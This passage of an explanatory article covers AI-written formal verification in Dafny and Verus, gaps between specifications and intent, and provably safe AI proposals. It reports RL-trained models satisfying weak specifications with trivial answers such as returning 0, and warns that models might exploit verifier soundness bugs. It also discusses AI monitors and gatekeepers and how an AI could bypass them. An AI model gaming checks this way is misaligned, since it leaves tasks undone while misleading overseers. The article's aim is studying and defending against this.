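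After five rounds, Qwen matched or beat the original Claude workers at starting, fixing and extending programs in Dafny and Verus. Its programs also became more varied, although models that train on their own output often become more repetitive. By the last round, Qwen's programs were more varied than Claude's on all four features, except lemma size in Verus.

More variety on these features does not necessarily mean better programs. The longest method in Qwen's last Dafny round, which the paper presents as a sign of growing complexity, is a 154-line series of similar checks on one small class and has no "ensures" lines. Claude's longest, at 95 lines, updates a database of species names and has to keep every cross-reference valid. The human-written programs in DafnyBench also still vary more than the generated ones in the structure of their annotations, which the system did not try to diversify.

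### How the trained model compares with Claude

The more important test is whether the data helps a model with programs that people wrote. Poesia and colleagues trained fresh copies of Qwen to restore annotations and to prove lemmas, then compared them with Claude Opus 4.5. Each attempt was independent, with no error messages from earlier attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

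| Task | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotations, VerusBench (149 programs) | 8.7% in one attempt | 43.0% in one | 43% in one |
| Annotations, DafnyBench (555 programs) | 19.5% in sixteen | 40.4% in sixteen | 41.4% in one |
| Lemmas from DafnyBench (357) | 4.5% in one | 25.5% in one | 61.6% in one |

The gains over the untrained model are large and probably understate the value of the data. Claude reasoned in writing before it answered, whereas the researchers had trained Qwen to answer directly. Needing sixteen attempts is also less of a handicap than it sounds, because a verifier can check each one. On VerusBench, though, older data gave much of the same gain. The same model trained on SAFE, an earlier collection of 20,000 Verus programs, scored 40.9% in one attempt. The new data had a clearer advantage with 32 attempts, at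 59% to 51%.

Amin gives a more favourable summary in her Manifund application, written before the paper came out, where she says that the data can "boost one-shot performance of open LLMs to be better than Claude Opus". The published comparisons do not support this. With one attempt each, the trained model tied with Claude on VerusBench and scored far lower on lemmas. On DafnyBench, it needed sixteen attempts to come close to Claude's single-attempt score. She may have had in mind the system's own tasks of starting, fixing and extending programs, where Qwen sometimes beat the Claude models it had learned from.

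Claude's 41.4% on DafnyBench may look like a collapse from the 96% that Bursuc and colleagues reported a year earlier, but the two figures measure different things. Poesia and colleagues removed the programs that Dafny can verify unaided, which left 555 of the 782, and gave Claude one attempt. The 96% includes the easy programs, allows ten attempts with error messages and pools several models. If the 227 missing programs counted as successes, Claude's score would be:

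```
(227 + 0.414 × 555) / 782  ≈  58%
```

That is close to the 54.6% that GPT-5.5 scored on the full set in one attempt.

The results on the Rust benchmark support Amin's view that frontier models can already write many of the proofs, so the strongest case for *Formal Disco* is that it helps open models catch up. The researchers trained only Qwen 2.5-Coder, which was already old when the paper appeared. A newer open model may already be better at Dafny and gain less from the data.

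## What a proof leaves open, and the step to safe AI

All of these scores count a program as a success when the verifier accepts it, but as LinearSearch showed, a specification with a missing line can let a useless program through. Suppose someone wants a method that sorts a list, and the specification asks only for ascending order:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)              // list s in, list r out
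  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]  // r is in ascending order
{
  r := [];                                                  // give back an empty list
}
```

Dafny accepts this, because an empty list has no two items that could be out of order. The specification needs a second line, "ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)", which requires r to contain the same items as s, each the same number of times.

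This is the simplest form of the intent gap, and experts miss it too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the items that two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it only required every item in the result to appear in both lists. It didn't require the result to include every shared item, so an empty list passed again.

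Large projects have the same problem. IronFleet is a system that runs across several computers and was verified in Dafny, but its specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers disabled the code that catches repeated requests, and the system still verified.

### Training on weak specifications

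Reinforcement learning makes weak specifications more dangerous, because it rewards a model for whatever passes. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis that Max Tegmark supervised, Max Tan trained a small open model to write Dafny programs and used Dafny's verdicts as the reward. On problems kept out of training, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. (The reward gave part credit for code that compiled but failed to verify, so 58.1% is not the share of problems solved.)

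Tan then read the model's answers to five of those problems. The specification for one, Cowbell Packing, required only that the answer not be negative, and the model returned 0. Another was to compute the remaining area of a farm, but its specification already contained a function that did this, so the model called it. Neither answer altered the specification or used a trick such as "assume false", so a check for cheating would have passed both. Five problems are too few to show how much of the 58.1% came from shortcuts like these.

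Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark on difficulty, how well the specification matched the description, and whether it gave away the answer. Only 1,149 tasks passed. Training on these raised the small model's reward to a peak of 24.7%, but it fell back to 9.7% by the end. Some of the drop from 58.1% must come from harder problems, since the filter also removed the easiest ones.

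A larger model, which could read Dafny's errors and try up to four times, went from solving 5.4% of the filtered problems to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract describes a rise from 9.7% to 31.1% after filtering, but the first figure is the small model's final reward for one attempt, and the second is the larger model's success rate over up to four.

### Amin's answer: claimcheck

Amin built claimcheck for a hackathon in February 2026, and Fernanda Graciolli presents it as a way to narrow the intent gap. According to Socket's *claimcheck* page, the tool takes a requirement in English and a Dafny lemma that is supposed to cover it. One model, by default Claude Haiku, translates the lemma back into English without seeing the requirement. A second model, Claude Sonnet, compares the translation with the requirement and marks the pair as confirmed or disputed.

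For the faulty Sort, the first model should report that the output is in ascending order. If the requirement was to return the same items in ascending order, the second model should notice that the items are missing. The first model works blind because a model that already knows what a lemma should mean may read that meaning into it. Amin's team tested this on 36 pairs from five small applications, including eight lemmas that they had made wrong on purpose:

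| Method | Correct judgments | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two models, the first one blind | 104 of 108 (96.3%) | 3 |
| One model, told to translate before comparing | 31 of 36 (86.1%) | 1 |
| Claude Code, with everything visible at once | 25 of 36 (69.4%) | 1 |

The 96.3% is less impressive than it looks, because a tool that confirmed every pair would score 78%. Catching wrong lemmas is what matters, and they account for only 24 of the 108 judgments. Socket doesn't break down the four errors. If all four were wrong lemmas that the tool let through, it caught 20 of 24. Still, the blind translation seems to help, and Claude Code without it scored below 78%.

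A later version works with LemmaScript, Midspiral's verifier for TypeScript. The developer writes a promise in English above a function, and the tool compares it with the function's specification. According to Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck* page, the tool also flags promises that have no corresponding specification.

Claimcheck cannot close the intent gap, because it compares the specification with a written requirement, which may itself be wrong. If the requirement for Sort were only that the output be in order, claimcheck would confirm that the translation matched it. English is also ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean 1, 2, 3, 4 or, if every repeated number is removed entirely, 1, 3, 4. Only the person who asked can say which is right. And if nobody thought to write a requirement down, claimcheck has nothing to compare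 the specification with.

A specification can also let a program do too little. An app that refused every request would never break a rule against negative quantities in a shopping cart. Fernanda Graciolli explains in *New Post* (January 2026) that Midspiral therefore also proves that its apps don't reject valid actions. To do this, the developer defines an "intent envelope", a formal rule for which interpretations of a request still serve the user's purpose, but this specification can also be wrong.

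### Testing the specification by breaking the code

Mutation testing looks for weak specifications without using English. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) makes a small change to a verified program, such as deleting a statement, and runs the verifier again. If the changed program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. A person has to check, because sometimes the change doesn't affect what the program does. The team ran the tool on 794 programs, inspected 284 of the changes that still verified by hand, and found five weak specifications.

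Silva and colleagues automated most of that inspection. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input:

```
A(x) = the set of outputs that the specification allows for input x
strong:  A(x) has exactly one member for every valid x
weak:    A(x) has more than one member for some valid x
```

With only its first line, the Sort specification allows [], [1, 2] and even [5, 7, 9] as outputs for the input [2, 1]. With the second line, it allows only [1, 2]. To show that a specification is strong, the tool uses Dafny to prove that any two outputs allowed for the same input must be equal. To show that it is weak, the tool finds a changed version of the program that still verifies and an input on which the two versions give different outputs. Anyone can recheck either kind of evidence with Dafny.

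The tool settled 91.3% of 3,910 methods automatically. In one of the two benchmarks, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong in single-method files turned out to be weak. One of these, for a method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder, required only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returned 0 also verified, although the original program returned 462 for one input.

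But a strong specification can still describe the wrong program. If someone asked for ascending order and the specification required descending order, the specification would count as strong because it allows exactly one output. Claimcheck could catch that mistake, so the two methods work better together.

Another option is to ask the user about concrete cases. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that might ask whether the shared items of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

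### When the checker is wrong

Even a perfect specification doesn't help if the verifier accepts a false proof. Amin's Manifund application lists a soundness bug in Twelf, a system for checking proofs about programming languages, as well as the ones in Java, Scala and Dafny. She published the Java bug with Ross Tate in 2016. *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* gives a program of about fifteen lines that Java's type checker accepts, even though the program treats a whole number as text.

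The type checker should make that impossible. The program gets around it with a kind of object that can exist only if one type is a special case of another, as integers are of numbers. If such an object existed for integers and text, a program could use any integer as text. The checker allows programs to refer to this object because it should be impossible to create. But Java also has null, which means "no object" and can be used wherever Java expects an object. Amin and Tate's program supplies null in place of the impossible object, and the checker accepts it.

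This flaw went unnoticed in Java for 12 years. Java stops the program at runtime, but in *Java is Unsound* Tate attributes this to luck, because the check that catches it exists only for compatibility with older code. Without that check, he writes, an attacker could have used the flaw to inject code. He answers the objection that nobody would ever write such a program by saying that soundness is a security guarantee, so what matters is whether someone *can* write it.

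That answer is stronger now that training rewards models for getting past a checker. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that an AI might exploit Lean's quirks, or even a real soundness bug, to make a bad proof look good, but said this had been rare so far.

One remedy is to prove that the verification tools themselves are correct. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, note that past work had found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. For a part of the language that includes loops, arrays and method calls, they wrote a new compiler and a new version of the step that turns a program into a formula to prove. They proved both correct in the HOL4 proof assistant. This would rule out a large class of errors, in which the formula or the compiled program doesn't match the Dafny source.

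It would not help with a bad specification, and it relies on the team's own mathematical definition of Dafny. That definition already differs from the official one in one detail, giving new arrays default contents where the Dafny manual allows any contents. Java shows how such a difference can matter. In the comments under the post, Tate says that researchers had proved Java's type system sound several times. The proofs were correct, but they described a version of Java without null.

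A proof also covers only the verified code. According to Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, a card game from Midspiral has a verified procedure for deciding whether two sets of cards can form equal expressions. A bug in the game's interface could still show the player the wrong cards.

Unverified code can also misuse verified code. One of Midspiral's examples is the function clamp, which keeps a number between a lower and an upper limit. Its proof assumes that the lower limit is no greater than the upper one. If unverified code passes 10 as the lower limit and 0 as the upper, the proof guarantees nothing about the result. Amin proposes extending LemmaScript beyond the verified core with runtime contracts, which check such conditions while the program runs. They would catch a bad call when it happens but would not prove that the program never makes one.

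### The argument for provably safe AI

Max Tegmark, who co-wrote DafnyBench with Amin, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to use proof for much more. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about their joint paper, Tegmark argues that guardrails that only try to prevent harm will fail against a superintelligent adversary. He wants harms such as an engineered pandemic to be impossible "according to the laws of physics", which no AI can break.

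In the plan, a person writes a specification for an AI tool, and a powerful AI then builds the tool along with a proof that it meets the specification. Both may be far too long for anyone to understand, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark mentions a proof checker of 350 lines of Python, which a person could read in full. Machines that could do great damage, such as DNA synthesisers and the chips in data centres, would not run anything that lacked a valid proof. He also wants the law to ban artificial general intelligence that has no provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds.

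Amin's case also depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro add the claim that people can specify and prove the absence of harm in the world, and critics object to that claim.

Someone would first have to define harm precisely. A DNA synthesiser could check every order against a list of known pathogens, and engineers could plausibly prove that it never makes anything on the list. But nobody can list all the unknown sequences that would hurt people. Similarly, a program might send only ordinary requests to other people's servers and still set off a bug that nobody knows about. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe those servers, including their bugs. This is the intent gap again, but here an omission from the specification could have much worse consequences.

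Even when the specification is right, a proof about the physical world is a proof about a model of it. In HACMS, a US defence research programme, verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by security testers. That is good evidence that verification can keep hackers out. The helicopter could still crash because of weather or worn parts, which the software proofs do not cover. Omohundro replies that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers have formal models based on those laws. But those models leave things out to keep the calculations manageable, and a determined adversary would look for those omissions.

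Neural networks are a further obstacle, since a large one consists of billions of learned numbers with no readable program inside. Tegmark suggests training a network to do a task and then having another AI extract what it learned as ordinary code. His team did this with a small network that had learned to add binary numbers. They automatically converted it into a Python program and proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly. This works as a demonstration, but addition has a simple algorithm and an obvious specification, and most of what people use language models for has neither.

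Omohundro's broader reply is that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones so that their safety is provable. This is the best answer to the objection about neural networks, and it doesn't require looking inside the network. For example, a network might run part of a power grid while a monitor watches it and a simpler backup controller can take over. The proof then covers all three together. But the monitor helps only if everything the AI does passes through it, and an AI that can use the internet and talk to people has many other ways to act.

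### ARIA's change of plan

The main publicly funded attempt at something like this is Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its original plan, published in 2024, centred on a "gatekeeper", which ARIA describes as an AI system that would use scientific models of the world and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

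In May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, published a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient. AI had also progressed faster than expected, and ARIA moved £18 million from training models to building verification tools. The first applications are in cybersecurity.

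The plan still reaches well beyond software, to areas such as energy grids and medical devices. Its guarantees there are more modest than Tegmark's. One is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. The plan also includes monitors that check whether the real world still fits the model. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. She leaves open how much the approach can gain from AI that is not reliable and aligned.

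### How far Amin goes

Amin's stated aim is narrower than Tegmark's and closer to ARIA's work on cybersecurity. In the Manifund application, she writes that she wants to give engineers "the tools they need to trust the code AI is generating". That covers the code but not the AI that writes it. An agent's proof that a shopping cart never holds a negative quantity would still be valid if the agent deleted the developer's files or leaked a password in the same session.

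The application does not mention provably safe AI, and writing a benchmark with Tegmark does not commit Amin to his programme. Her tools could still be useful to it, particularly Claimcheck, which deals with the specifications that Ammann expects trust to rest on. So far, her team has tested Claimcheck only on small applications.
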